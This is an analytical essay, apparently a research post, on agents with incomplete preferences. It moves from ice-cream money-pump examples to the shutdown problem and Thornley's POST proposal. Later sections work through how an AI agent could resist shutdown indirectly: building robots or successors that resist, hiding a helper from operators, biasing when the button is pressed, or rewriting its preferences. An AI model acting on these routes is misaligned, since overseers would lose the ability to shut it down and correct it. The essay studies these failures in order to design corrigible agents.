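Some of the dispute is only about words. Both sides expect the customer who gave up mint choc chip for pistachio to refuse plain mint, but they disagree about whether to call that refusal a preference for pistachio over plain mint.

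But the two meanings can also lead to different verdicts on whether an agent is safe. Petersen notes that an agent with two acceptable options might always choose the same one. An AI system that always chose to keep running whenever DSM left the choice open would still have its gap in Petersen's sense, but not the revealed gap that Wentworth wants, especially if it also gave something up to keep running. Petersen's results can't settle Wentworth's question by themselves, because DSM doesn't determine how an agent chooses between acceptable options or forbid it from giving something up to move from one to another.

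## By its own preferences, would an agent with gaps hand over to a complete successor?

Building a successor is one of the agent's options, so the agent can compare the gamble of handing over with the gamble of carrying on by itself. The agent strictly prefers to hand over only if the successor does better on every completion of the agent's preferences. If the successor does better on some completions and worse on others, the agent has a gap between handing over and carrying on, and may do either.

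A complete successor acts on a single ranking, and the agent has no preference for that ranking over the others that fit its preferences. For the agent to prefer handing over, the successor must also do well by those other rankings. Its ability to do so depends mostly on how badly the agent would have done without it.

### Sending someone else to the shop

In the single-souring pump, a myopic customer who flips coins ends up with plain mint a quarter of the time. Suppose the customer could instead send someone with complete preferences to the shop.

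A successor that ranks mint choc chip above pistachio keeps the mint choc chip. One that ranks pistachio higher switches to pistachio. One that is indifferent takes either, and if it takes pistachio, it then refuses plain mint. The customer could also draw lots, sending the mint lover three times out of four and the pistachio lover otherwise. The table uses the invented scores for richness and freshness from earlier.

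| Who goes to the shop | Mint choc chip | Pistachio | Plain mint | Richness | Freshness | Does the customer prefer this to going? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2 | 2.25 | |
| Successor that ranks mint choc chip first | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Successor that ranks pistachio first | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 | 1 | Gap |
| Successor indifferent between the two | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | 2 | Gap |
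| Mint lover or pistachio lover, by lot | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2.25 | 2.5 | Yes |

The indifferent successor never brings home plain mint, but the customer doesn't strictly prefer to send it, because it replaces a quarter-chance of plain mint with a quarter-chance of pistachio, and the customer can't compare the two flavours. Drawing lots replaces the same quarter-chance of plain mint with mint choc chip and leaves the chance of pistachio unchanged.

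The "yes" for the mint lover depends on an exact tie in richness scores. If pistachio scored 4 for richness, the customer's own trip would average 2.25 and the mint lover's would still average 2, which would make a gap. More generally, put plain mint at 0 and mint choc chip at 1, and let b be the value of pistachio on some completion. A successor that gets mint choc chip with probability a, and pistachio otherwise, beats the customer by a − 1/2 + (3/4 − a)b. If b can be any number, this is positive for every b only when a is exactly 3/4, where it equals 1/4. With any other a, the successor does worse on some completion that puts pistachio far enough above or below the mints.

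The ice cream customer's gap has a limited width, so b has limits and the customer also strictly prefers a few other mixtures. Under POST, b has no limits. If the pistachio is an eleven-step trajectory and the mints are ten-step ones, the agent strictly prefers only those successors of this kind that leave the probability of each length unchanged.

### What a small price does

The agent would not choose even those successors if they cost something. Suppose a POST agent is myopic, and that A is a ten-step trajectory that earns a million dollars, B is an eleven-step trajectory that earns fifty dollars, and A-minus is a ten-step trajectory that earns one dollar. The agent can hire the successors that get A three times out of four and B otherwise, but it must pay one dollar whichever they get.

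The ten-step trajectories contribute $500,000.25 to the agent's expected earnings if it acts for itself and $749,999.25 if it pays for a successor, a gain of $249,999. Paying reduces the contribution of the eleven-step trajectories by 25 cents, because the agent gets one a quarter of the time and is a dollar poorer when it does. POST doesn't specify how much an eleven-step dollar counts against a ten-step one. If a completion counts it a million times as much, the lost 25 cents are worth $250,000, and paying for the successor is a mistake. So the agent has a gap between paying and not paying.

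Lowering the price doesn't help, since some completion will always give more weight to dollars in eleven-step trajectories. The problem is that the agent pays in trajectories of both lengths. If it paid only in ten-step trajectories, every completion would favour paying any price below $333,333.

These figures assume only POST. Thornley adds conditions which, together with POST, imply that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. He notes in a footnote that such an agent's preferences are complete in deployment. It would therefore have a definite preference about paying the dollar, and it would pay unless it cared vastly more about eleven-step trajectories.

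### How should the agent compare the gambles?

Some decision theorists would let the customer turn down even the free lottery that swaps plain mint for mint choc chip. Suppose the lots happen to send the pistachio lover on exactly the occasions when the customer would have ended up with plain mint, and the mint lover on all the others, when the customer would have had mint choc chip or pistachio. Then the customer never prefers the successor's cone to their own, because the two are always either the same or separated by a gap. Under statewise maximality, the customer may decline. Under the rule that Francis and Gustafsson defend in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, they must prefer to send the successor, since the overall chances are better and it doesn't matter how the occasions line up.

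*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) raises a different doubt, about using sets of utility functions at all. Its negative dominance principle forbids preferring one gamble to another unless some possible outcome of the preferred gamble is better than some possible outcome of the other. The principle seems hard to deny, but it conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Under that axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which of them an agent prefers. The paper keeps negative dominance and rejects independence.

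Suppose the customer would otherwise come home with vanilla, which scores 2.2 for richness and 1.8 for freshness, and has a preference gap between vanilla and each of pistachio and mint choc chip. Tossing a coin between the mint lover and the pistachio lover gives average scores of 2.5 and 2, which beat vanilla on both. By the set of utility functions, the customer therefore strictly prefers to delegate. By negative dominance they don't, because they prefer neither of the possible cones to vanilla. Comparing average scores can therefore make agents with gaps seem more willing to hand over than they should be. This objection doesn't apply to the earlier lottery, because mint choc chip beats plain mint.

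### Who would want a commitment device?

The calculations so far compare a successor with a myopic customer, who is the easiest to improve on. But this customer judges each step alone, so they don't consider what a successor would do at the second offer. To want a successor, they would have to look ahead when hiring but not when choosing at the counter, which is the inconsistent myopia that Wentworth and Lorell admit to in *Why Not Subagents?* A customer who can do the calculations in the table can also use them to turn down the plain mint.

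A customer who follows the veto rule has a stronger reason to hand over. In the reversed pump they hold plain mint, and they refuse pistachio even though it leads to mint choc chip. A successor that makes both trades is certain to get mint choc chip, which every completion ranks above plain mint. The customer would even pay for this, up to the value of the chips, because both the cone they give up and the cone they get are mint. A commenter beneath *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues more generally that an agent that fails to use such routes across its gaps, and can see that it is failing, will modify itself to stop. That seems right, but the agent only needs to change the veto rule. A successor with all the customer's gaps and a plan to make both trades would get the same cone.

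Resolute agents gain nothing from a successor that faces the same offers. If such an agent strictly preferred the successor's results to its own, it could have planned to get those results itself, drawing lots if necessary. It would then have chosen a plan while preferring another that was open to it, which resolute agents don't do. The argument covers any agent that reliably carries out an undominated plan, including one that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) with the same plans open to it. It doesn't cover successors that are faster or can be in two places at once. An agent might well want one of those whether or not its preferences have gaps, but a successor doesn't need complete preferences to be faster.

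Sophisticated agents foresee their own later choices but can't bind themselves to choose differently, so they may want a commitment device, which settles those choices in advance. In Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, for example, the sophisticated customer pays a penny to keep a mint choc chip cone that they could have kept for nothing.

If the customer had sent the mint lover, it would have refused all four offers and brought the mint choc chip home for free. Every completion of the customer's preferences ranks a free mint choc chip above the same cone for a penny, so the customer strictly prefers to send the mint lover and would pay any fee below a penny to do so. A pistachio lover would bring home a free pistachio, which the customer can't compare with a mint choc chip that cost a penny. So even here, the agent has a reason to build only one of these two complete successors.

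It also has an alternative to both. A successor with the customer's own gaps and a firm plan to refuse all four offers does exactly as well as the mint lover. The plan has to be that specific, because a successor that planned only to come home without paying might choose the pistachio, and the customer would have no strict preference for that.

The complete successor has one advantage as a commitment device. It refuses pistachio because it ranks pistachio lower, so its refusal doesn't depend on a plan that a philosophical argument might undermine. But it will also favour mint in every shop it ever visits, when the customer only wanted four offers refused. The customer's preferences don't determine how to weigh that advantage against this drawback.

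### Wentworth's translation and Petersen's challenge

Wentworth expects a single agent to commit itself wherever the subagents that represent it would make a deal. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen challenged him to name a commitment that an agent following DSM would itself strictly prefer, and Wentworth didn't offer one.

Wentworth's translation from subagents to a single agent works for some starting points. A deal that leaves every subagent better off than the agent's present behaviour also does better on every ranking those subagents represent, which is roughly what it takes for the agent to prefer it. Such deals exist when the agent currently vetoes trades or flips coins. An agent that already follows an undominated plan has no such deal available, for the same reason that a resolute agent gains nothing. So Petersen's challenge looks impossible to meet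 on the terms he set, but those terms exclude most of the agents Wentworth had in mind.

The "roughly" is needed because Petersen and Wentworth differ on how many subagents there are. Petersen counts one for every coherent completion, which makes five in the ice cream example. Wentworth called the full set overkill and used two. Applied to ice cream, one of these would rank pistachio first and be indifferent between the two mints. The other would rank mint choc chip first, then plain mint, then pistachio, with scores of, say, 1, 0.5 and 0.

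A successor that brings home mint choc chip 70 per cent of the time and pistachio otherwise would be better for both subagents than the myopic customer. The pistachio lover's chance of pistachio rises from 25 to 30 per cent, and the other's average score rises from 0.625 to 0.7. But if the customer's gap is wide, one of their completions puts pistachio so far below both mints that the extra 5 percentage points of pistachio outweigh everything else. The customer therefore has a gap between the successor and staying myopic, although both subagents prefer the successor.

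Two subagents are enough to recover how the customer ranks the cones, but not how they rank successors, which are gambles over cones. Leaving completions out makes the customer seem more willing to hand over than they are. Petersen agreed that the full set of completions isn't always necessary, at least for ordinal preferences (those that give only the order of the options), but said he had no clear picture of when it is.

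As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a formal treatment of whether agents with gaps in their preferences would build successors without gaps. Thornley's paper on POST agents comes closest, but it gives the matter only a paragraph, on money pumps and resolute choice. Petersen concludes that anyone worried about completion has to consider the particular preferences and choices involved. Both respond to the claim that an agent with gaps has a reason to complete its preferences, but neither rules out that it might do so for no reason.

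### Five hundred chances

Suppose an agent can replace itself at any time, for free, with a complete successor that would carry out a plan the agent already finds acceptable. The agent has no reason to do this and no reason not to. On Thornley's definition of a lack of preference, it would sometimes do it. If it does so with probability 0.01, independently at each chance, the probability that it still has its gaps is about 50 per cent after 69 chances and about 0.7 per cent after 500 (0.99 to the power of 500).

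Once a successor ranks mint choc chip above pistachio, it has no reason to reopen the gap unless it gets something in return, because doing so would mean sometimes ending up with pistachio. So an agent that loses a gap, even by accident, can't be expected to regain it.

The figure of 0.01 is invented, and small changes to the set-up matter a great deal.

| What the handover does to the agent's prospects | Chance of handing over each time | Gaps survive 500 chances |
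|---|---|---|
| No cost or saving | 1% | 0.7% |
| No cost or saving | 0.1% | 61% |
| Small cost, agent compares whole plans | 0.01%, by mistake | 95% |
| Small saving | 100% | Never |

The cost helps because the agent can do for itself whatever the successor would do. If the mint lover charges a penny, the customer can keep the mint choc chip without the mint lover's help and save the penny. Sending the mint lover is then a dominated plan, and DSM rules it out at every later chance as well. The remaining chance of delegation depends on how often the customer makes mistakes.

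This protection depends on comparing whole plans. A customer might compare the mint lover only with their own habit of flipping a coin between flavours. They are then choosing between a mint choc chip that costs a penny and a free cone with the flavour decided by a coin flip. They have a gap between those options, so the penny doesn't stop them from handing over to the mint lover.

A small saving has the opposite effect, and a complete successor could plausibly provide one because it doesn't need the record that DSM requires. If it would carry out the same plan with less memory, and the agent cares at all about memory use, every completion favours the handover and the agent makes it at the first opportunity. The agent builds the successor only once, but lighter record-keeping saves a little at every later choice, so over a long enough life the savings could easily exceed the resources spent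 on building it. A designer who wanted the gaps to last would have to ensure that they take few resources to maintain or many to complete.

A resolute agent that decides at the start never to complete its preferences is less likely to drift into completing them, because it faces the question once instead of 500 times. An agent following DSM can reconsider at every step, and DSM permits it to complete its preferences when it loses nothing by doing so.

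### Does goal preservation protect a gap?

The usual reason for expecting AI systems not to drift like this is Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a version of this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with the policy it will follow at the next step. The agent can make almost any change to itself at any time, and what it does depends on how it evaluates the future.

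Suppose an agent with a utility function can modify itself. If it judges the future by the utility function it will have then, it does best to give itself one that scores every outcome as perfect. If it overlooks how changing itself affects its later choices, it may damage itself by accident. But if it foresees those effects and judges by its present utility function, every policy it adopts will choose as well, by that function, as the one it started with. This is because adopting a policy that would choose badly after some observation the agent thinks possible has lower expected utility than keeping the old one, so the agent doesn't adopt it.

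The theorem, unlike an earlier result by Hibbard, allows the agent to break ties however it likes. It carries over only in part to agents with gaps, even though an agent that follows DSM also chooses arbitrarily among acceptable options. The proof still excludes a change that is worse on every completion, but it no longer excludes a change that the agent can't compare with staying as it is. Such changes can add up in a way that ties can't, since a thousand changes that each leave expected utility the same leave it the same at the end.

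A customer with preferential gaps who would have come home with mint choc chip might replace themselves with a successor that has the same gaps and will come home with pistachio. That successor might replace itself with one that will come home with plain mint. Neither handover goes against the preferences of the agent that makes it, but together they form the single-souring pump, with successors in place of cones. DSM would prevent this only if each agent passed on its record of what it had ruled out. A first successor with complete preferences would also prevent it if it ranked pistachio above plain mint.

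The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent would preserve a gap for its own sake. Everitt and colleagues assume that utility depends on what the agent does in the world and what it observes, not on how it has modified itself. An agent with gaps that cares only about these things loses nothing it values when a gap closes, because a completion keeps every preference it had. Everitt and colleagues note that one could instead penalise self-modification in the utility function. But some modifications are useful, such as those that save computing time, and it may be hard to permit only those.

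Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents must preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that they need not. They say that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time it would fail, it no longer has the goal. A critic in the discussion of the paper answers with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. The critic says that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, since she still wants the wall blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

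The critic's argument seems stronger, but it makes little difference to gaps, because an agent that fills one doesn't give up anything it wanted. Marian's mistake was to do exactly that, whereas the customer who comes to rank pistachio below mint choc chip still wants every chocolate chip they wanted before. Southan also stresses that the paper doesn't predict that AI systems will change their goals, only that doing so wouldn't be irrational. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that instrumental rationality gives agents with randomly selected desires a bias towards preserving them, which is weaker than a requirement. All of these views allow an agent to complete its preferences, but none gives it a reason to.

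### Reasons that have nothing to do with exploitation

An agent might dislike facing a choice between options it can't rank. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* formally models this with a decision maker who chooses a menu now and an option from it later. She expects still to be unsure of her preferences when she picks the option, and fears picking the one that turns out to be worst. She ignores options that are inferior whatever her preferences turn out to be, and prefers menus with fewer of the others.

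Suppose the customer thinks it equally likely that mint choc chip will be worth 3 to them and pistachio 1, or the reverse. Either cone alone is worth 2 on average. If the shop offers both, they fear getting the worse one in either case, so they value the menu at 1. They would pay to have a flavour removed, and a successor that ranks the flavours would in effect remove one at every shop.

But the aversion doesn't determine which successor they should send, since the mint lover and the pistachio lover are worth 2 each. It is also a separate attitude from the gap, as Petersen's mule has a gap but might have no feelings about it.

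*Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* reaches the opposite conclusion from a different starting point. Its decision maker keeps her options open when in doubt, and under standard assumptions even the slightest indecisiveness then makes her prefer flexibility everywhere. An irreversible handover to a complete successor leaves almost no flexibility, so such an agent would avoid it.

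Which model suits an agent depends partly on whether it expects to work out what it prefers. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that AI agents currently can't do so by deliberation. To settle a hard choice that way, an agent has to change itself so that it prefers one of the options, and there is no known way for an AI agent to do that. The paper grants that some algorithms can modify their own reward models to a limited extent. If it is right, an AI system gains little by waiting for its own deliberation to close a gap in its preferences, though it might still learn something from the people it works for. The same argument weakens the case for the successor, because the agent would have picked the successor's ranking arbitrarily.

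Other people may also prefer to deal with an agent that has a ranking. Suppose the shop takes a penny off for customers who order the day before. A customer who usually flips a coin at the counter can flip it a day early and order whatever comes up. This gives them the same chance of each flavour and saves them a penny, so every completion of their preferences favours ordering early. They still have a gap between the flavours.

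The shop might want more than that, such as an assurance about the next hundred visits from a customer it has no reason to trust. It could then insist on a ranking it can inspect instead of a promise. The customer could draw lots between the mint lover and the pistachio lover, which keeps the overall chances the same and earns the discount on both flavours. This is better on every completion of the customer's preferences, as long as the customer cares only about the overall chances and not about variety between visits. It is one of the few cases in which the agent strictly prefers a complete successor and a planning successor with gaps won't do, because the shop gives the discount for the ranking itself. That would change if the shop learned to check plans as easily as rankings.

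## Could a gap over shutdown be lost through delegation?

Developers would be relying on a gap over shutdown, so losing it could cause harm, unlike losing a gap between pistachio and mint ice cream. Under POST, the gap over shutdown is supposed to keep an agent from interfering with its shutdown button. This safeguard fails if the agent's other preferences favour interfering or building something that interferes on its behalf.

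### Pressing the button just as often

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth adapts the pizza contract to a shutdown button. As before, A1 and A2 are outcomes in which the button is not pressed and the agent earns its user one dollar or two dollars, respectively. B is the outcome in which the button is pressed. The agent commits in advance to causing a press in some cases that would have ended in A1, and to preventing a press in equally many cases where it could then reach A2. The odds in the table are invented.

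| | A1 | A2 | B | Average earnings without a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the button alone | 40% | 10% | 50% | $1.20 |
| Agent makes the trade | 10% | 40% | 50% | $1.80 |

The trade moves probability from A1 to A2 and leaves the chance of a press at 50 per cent, so the agent prefers it despite having a gap between B and each of the other outcomes.

A reader of the post asked what harm this does if the button is pressed just as often as before. Another replied that people want a button so that they can choose when to press it. With these odds, the agent would keep running three times out of five when its operators wanted it to stop, and stop three times out of five when they wanted it to continue.

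### From POST to Neutrality

Thornley argues that POST agents won't give anything up to resist shutdown. POST is about trajectories, but an agent in the world chooses between gambles over trajectories, so he first extends the condition to gambles. Under this extended condition, the agent prefers one gamble to another only if both give some chance to exactly the same shutdown times. He derives this from POST and three conditions he expects competent agents to meet, including negative dominance.

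He then argues that the gambles a competent agent faces always give some probability to the same shutdown times. Early shutdown might have a 1 per cent chance if the agent resists and a 99 per cent chance if it allows shutdown, but it is possible either way. An agent that gave some shutdown time zero probability could never change its mind about that time, even if it heard God announce it, and would accept absurd bets against it.

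The last step uses the example of the customer who won't bribe the shop owner to bias the wheel. If an agent lacks a preference between several gambles, it prefers not to give anything up to shift probability between them. This implies Neutrality, which means that the agent reliably chooses one option over another if it is at least as good given each possible shutdown time and better given at least one, however the two options affect the chances of those times.

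In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of resources on resisting it.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because whenever shutdown comes, the agent gets one more paperclip than if it had resisted. There is some experimental evidence for this behaviour. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose randomly between trajectory lengths. In new environments, these agents were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when shutdown came.

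Neutrality rules out resisting shutdown only when resisting uses up something the agent could otherwise have used. Thornley thinks it almost always does, since time, energy and computation used to resist can't go towards the agent's goals. He discusses two exceptions. First, a paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the cheapest site. Developers can guard against this by having several buttons. Second, the agent might take its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful and will make many more paperclips, which would make resisting look better given late shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after barely resisting would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, it raises its chance of a late shutdown only from 10 to 10.01 per cent.

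Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent can earn a dollar now, or three dollars later if it is still running. The first option is better given early shutdown and the second given late shutdown. Thornley therefore also requires that the agent have complete preferences among gambles of any one length, have transitive preferences, and satisfy a weak version of the independence axiom. Developers also train it to treat certain coin flips as equally good, which fixes how much a dollar before an early shutdown counts relative to a dollar before a late one. Together with Neutrality, these conditions imply Neutrality+, under which the agent works out its expected utility given each shutdown time and adds these up, ignoring how likely each time is. If a dollar counts the same either way, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

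An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ can rank any two gambles that have the same possible shutdown times. If Thornley is right that it never faces any others once deployed, its choices will show no gaps. The gaps matter during training, when they give the agent a ranking that ignores the probabilities of different shutdown times. For shutdown, then, which complete ranking an agent ends up with matters more than whether it ends up with one. For example, ranking gambles by expected number of paperclips would keep every preference a POST agent has between trajectories, but would make the agent resist shutdown.

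### Can trammelling undo Neutrality?

In a comment beneath Wentworth's post, Thornley replied that trammelling only turns gaps into preferences and can't reverse a preference the agent already has. A neutral agent already prefers allowing shutdown to giving something up to resist it.

A remaining worry is that a long series of choices would turn the agent's gap between one paperclip with early shutdown and two with late shutdown into a preference for the latter, which would favour resisting shutdown. Thornley answered that, for this to happen, the agent would first have to choose between those two outcomes alone, and only later between gambles that contain them. It would have to give some shutdown times zero probability at first and a positive probability later, which he doesn't expect of competent agents.

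This is a good answer for plain resistance, which is worse given every shutdown time, but the button trade is worse only given a press. Suppose the trade costs the agent c dollars whatever happens. The agent is then c dollars worse off given a press, and 60 cents minus c better off without one. If c is less than 60 cents, neither option is at least as good both with and without a press, so Neutrality doesn't forbid the trade. If dollars count the same in both cases, Neutrality+ requires the trade whenever c is below 30 cents.

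### The coin and the robot

Thornley's paper discusses this kind of problem under a name that Soares and colleagues gave it, managing the news. In his main example, an agent earns its user one dollar in each of its first two steps, and during the first it learns the result of a coin toss. On tails, it runs for a third step, earns nothing more and shuts down. On heads, there is an 80 per cent chance of shutdown after the second step, but if the agent gets to run for a third step it earns three more dollars. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads, which cuts the chance of early shutdown on heads to 20 per cent. (Thornley's description swaps the sides of the coin at one point, but his figures fit this version.)

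| Outcome | Without the robot | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Early shutdown, $2 earned | 40% | 10% |
| Late shutdown, $2 earned | 50% | 50% |
| Late shutdown, $5 earned | 10% | 40% |

If shutdown is early, the agent has earned two dollars with or without the robot. If shutdown is late, it expects (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = $2.50 without the robot and (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 = $3.33 with it. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to build the robot if it is free, even though the agent gives no weight to the chance of running for longer. The robot helps because it moves some heads cases, which pay well, into the late-shutdown group and so raises that group's average.

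Thornley replies that a robot would cost something. If it costs $1 in the first step, the agent expects $1 given early shutdown and $2.33 given late shutdown, a total of $3.33. Without the robot, the total is $2 + $2.50 = $4.50, so the agent doesn't build it. If the robot costs c dollars, the total with it is 5.33 − 2c, which equals 4.5 when c is 5/12, or about 42 cents. The agent will build any robot that costs less than that.

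How much protection this gives depends on how much a dollar counts in each case and how much the agent stands to earn, and developers may not be able to control either. They choose how much a dollar counts, but if they want an agent that invests for the long term, they need to give late shutdowns more weight. If dollars count nine times as much given late shutdown, the break-even price rises to 75 cents. If the agent stood to earn $3 million on heads instead of $3, it would pay up to about $417,000 for the robot. The robot's price doesn't rise with the agent's potential gain, so cost deters the agent least when the stakes are highest.

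Other devices would suit the agent even better. One device could press the button on tails, when there is nothing more to earn. Another could resist on heads and also press on tails just often enough to keep early shutdowns at 40 per cent, as in Wentworth's trade.

| What the agent builds | Chance of early shutdown | Expected earnings if early | Expected earnings if late | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
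| Nothing | 40% | $2 | $2.50 | |
| Robot that resists on heads | 10% | $2 | $3.33 | $0.42 |
| Robot that resists on heads and sometimes presses on tails | 40% | $2 | $4 | $0.75 |
| Robot that always presses on tails | 90% | $2 | $5 | $1.25 |

The last robot doesn't resist at all, because once every tails case ends early, the late cases all pay five dollars, and resisting on heads would not raise their average. This supports another of Thornley's replies, that an agent able to manage the news easily would mostly arrange to shut itself down on all but the very best news, which he calls fairly benign. Shutting itself down is much safer than resisting, but the user would lose the agent nine times out of ten, and an agent that causes its own shutdown still fails one of the requirements of the shutdown problem.

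Thornley also expects the agent to build its robot in the open. Suppose a hidden robot costs a dollar and brings a 1 per cent chance that people shut the agent down immediately, while an unconcealed one costs fifty cents and brings a 99 per cent chance. A neutral agent chooses the unconcealed robot, because it ignores the chance of immediate shutdown and is fifty cents better off whichever later time it is shut down. Its overseers can then notice and intervene. This is a strong reply when hiding the robot costs extra, but it gives no protection if the cheapest robot is also hard to notice, for example if it is just a few lines in a program the agent was writing anyway.

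Current tests of shutdown behaviour wouldn't reveal an agent like this. Biyani and colleagues point out that the tests check whether agents comply with a request once it arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would score as fully compliant. In the coin example, any interference takes place before the toss, and an agent without a robot would comply even after heads. If resisting costs a dollar, the agent would earn a dollar more by not resisting, given either shutdown time.

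### A reason to rewrite itself

In a footnote to the robot case, Thornley shows that neutral agents violate the independence axiom, because mixing two gambles with a third can reverse the agents' preference between the two. His example uses these gambles.

| Gamble | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| X (allow shutdown) | 80%, $1 | 20%, $6 |
| Y (resist shutdown) | 20%, $1 | 80%, $5 |
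| Z | | 100%, $1 |

A neutral agent prefers X to Y, since they pay the same given early shutdown and X pays a dollar more given late shutdown. Suppose a coin flip gives it Z on tails and either X or Y on heads. Given late shutdown, it expects $1.83 if heads gives X and $2.78 if heads gives Y, so it prefers Y before the flip. Once the coin lands heads, it prefers X again.

Gustafsson describes money pumps against agents that violate independence, and Thornley accepts that neutral agents might modify their preferences to escape them. An agent that came to prefer Y to X would resist shutdown whenever resisting gave it Y. This threat is more serious than those from gaps alone, because a neutral agent that foresees such a money pump has a definite reason to bind itself, whereas an agent that already follows an undominated plan has no reason of its own to fill a gap.

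Thornley's replies are much the same as for the robot. Changing its own preferences is likely to be difficult and resource-intensive for an AI system, and people can make it more so. The agent will use the method that takes the fewest resources, which is likely to be overt. It has almost no better option than to make itself shut down immediately unless it gets the best news.

Resolute choice complicates this defence, because a resolute agent can bind itself without building a robot or editing its preferences. Suppose resisting on heads would cost the agent k dollars at the time, and it has no easy way to bring about its own shutdown on tails. If it plans from the start to resist on heads, it expects 2 − k dollars given early shutdown and 3.33 − 0.44k given late shutdown. Under Neutrality+, it prefers this plan to never resisting if k is below about 58 cents. A resolute agent would make the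 plan and carry it out, even though it would prefer to let the shutdown happen when the time came to resist.

Thornley relies on resolute choice to protect POST from money pumps, but that conflicts with his reply here, which relies on the agent being unable to bind itself easily. Neither DSM nor his rule against choosing anything worse than an option one has turned down causes the same problem, because both settle only the choices that the agent's preferences leave open, and after heads the agent prefers not to resist. Developers would therefore want an agent that remembers what it turned down but doesn't stick to every plan it makes.

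### Whose shutdown does the gap cover?

An agent might build a successor with complete preferences that ranks outcomes only by the number of paperclips, and that successor might resist its own shutdown. Whether a neutral agent would hand over to it depends on how the agent measures the length of a trajectory. If it counts the time until the successor shuts down, handing over amounts to choosing Resist in Thornley's first example. The agent prefers Allow, so it wouldn't hand over.

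But Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the agent's receipt of a particular signal, where only its own signal counts. He illustrates an advantage of this definition with a trash-collecting robot that can cross a busy road at once or wait until the road is clear. Its shutdown signal will come at the fifth step either way. If it crosses at once, it has a 50% chance of collecting one unit of trash in each of four steps and a 50% chance of being hit by a car and collecting nothing, so it expects two units. If it waits, it loses the first step and collects three. A neutral robot waits, because a collision is not a shutdown and the robot can therefore give up a step of collecting to avoid one.

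The same reasoning applies to anything useful that the agent builds. Suppose the robot has a helper that collects the trash, and there is an even chance that the operators will switch the helper off before it starts. The robot can spend the first step hiding the helper. If the robot's own shutdown signal will still come at the fifth step, the figures are the same as before: two units for leaving the helper in view and three for hiding it. The neutral robot hides the helper because it has a gap over its own shutdown but a plain preference about the helper's, just as it has about cars.

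The robot would protect the helper from people trying to switch the helper off even if no gap closed and the helper satisfied POST perfectly and never resisted anything itself.

The problem is worse if the agent cares about what happens after its own shutdown. Among trajectories of the same length, Thornley's paperclip agent prefers whichever results in more paperclips. If paperclips made after its shutdown count, a successor that outlives the agent improves every trajectory, whether shutdown comes early or late. If building the successor takes few resources compared with what it will produce, Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The agent would then want the successor to run for as long as possible.

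One remedy is to extend the gap to successors by measuring a trajectory's length up to the last shutdown among the agent and everything it has built. A successor that outlived the agent would then make the trajectory longer, and the agent would have no preference between that trajectory and a shorter one. Wentworth suggests something similar when he says that shutting down presumably includes the AI's "associated tools/children". But developers would have to decide what counts as a successor. A copy running on another company's servers surely does. A factory, a program the agent wrote for a customer, or another AI system it persuaded to help is harder to classify. A rule that listed such cases would be much more complicated than the simple pattern of choice that made POST attractive.

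Thornley notes in the paper that new agents might resist shutdown. When a reader asked whether a POST agent could be kept from wanting to create such agents, he conceded that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create ones that people can shut down. His main reply is that an agent will find it easier to copy itself than to build something different. He adds that a POST agent won't give anything up to hide what it builds, so people will notice. But that follows only if the agent would be hiding things to postpone its own shutdown. The trash robot spends a step hiding its helper so that the helper can keep working. In another reply, Thornley argued that people who caught an agent doing something they wanted to stop would probably shut the agent down. That would protect them if they also found and stopped everything it had built.

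Rubi Hudson's *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) defends a narrow target like Thornley's. Hudson proposes reducing corrigibility to a bare minimum and solving that first, and argues that getting an agent to build corrigible subagents doesn't go against the nature of goal-directed agents. In the comments, Hudson says that once an agent is indifferent to having its goals changed, a preference against manipulating its programmers is not unnatural either. On this approach, developers could make the agent's ordinary goals include building only agents that people can shut down.

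For a POST agent, such a preference would have to hold between trajectories of the same length, where POST leaves the agent's preferences open. An agent that cared only about paperclips would not care whether people could shut down its successors. So Hudson's approach can supply what is missing only if developers also teach the agent something about what it should want. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) has since proposed a method that doesn't depend on gaps. It turns nearly any goal into one that gives the agent no reason to avoid proper updates or shutdown, using predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up.

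### Reasons for people to remove the gap

The pressure to replace a neutral agent may come from its users. In the June 2026 critique, Thorstad compares an agent trained towards POST to someone who reasons that they should never pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can given each possible trajectory length but ignores its power to lengthen the trajectory.

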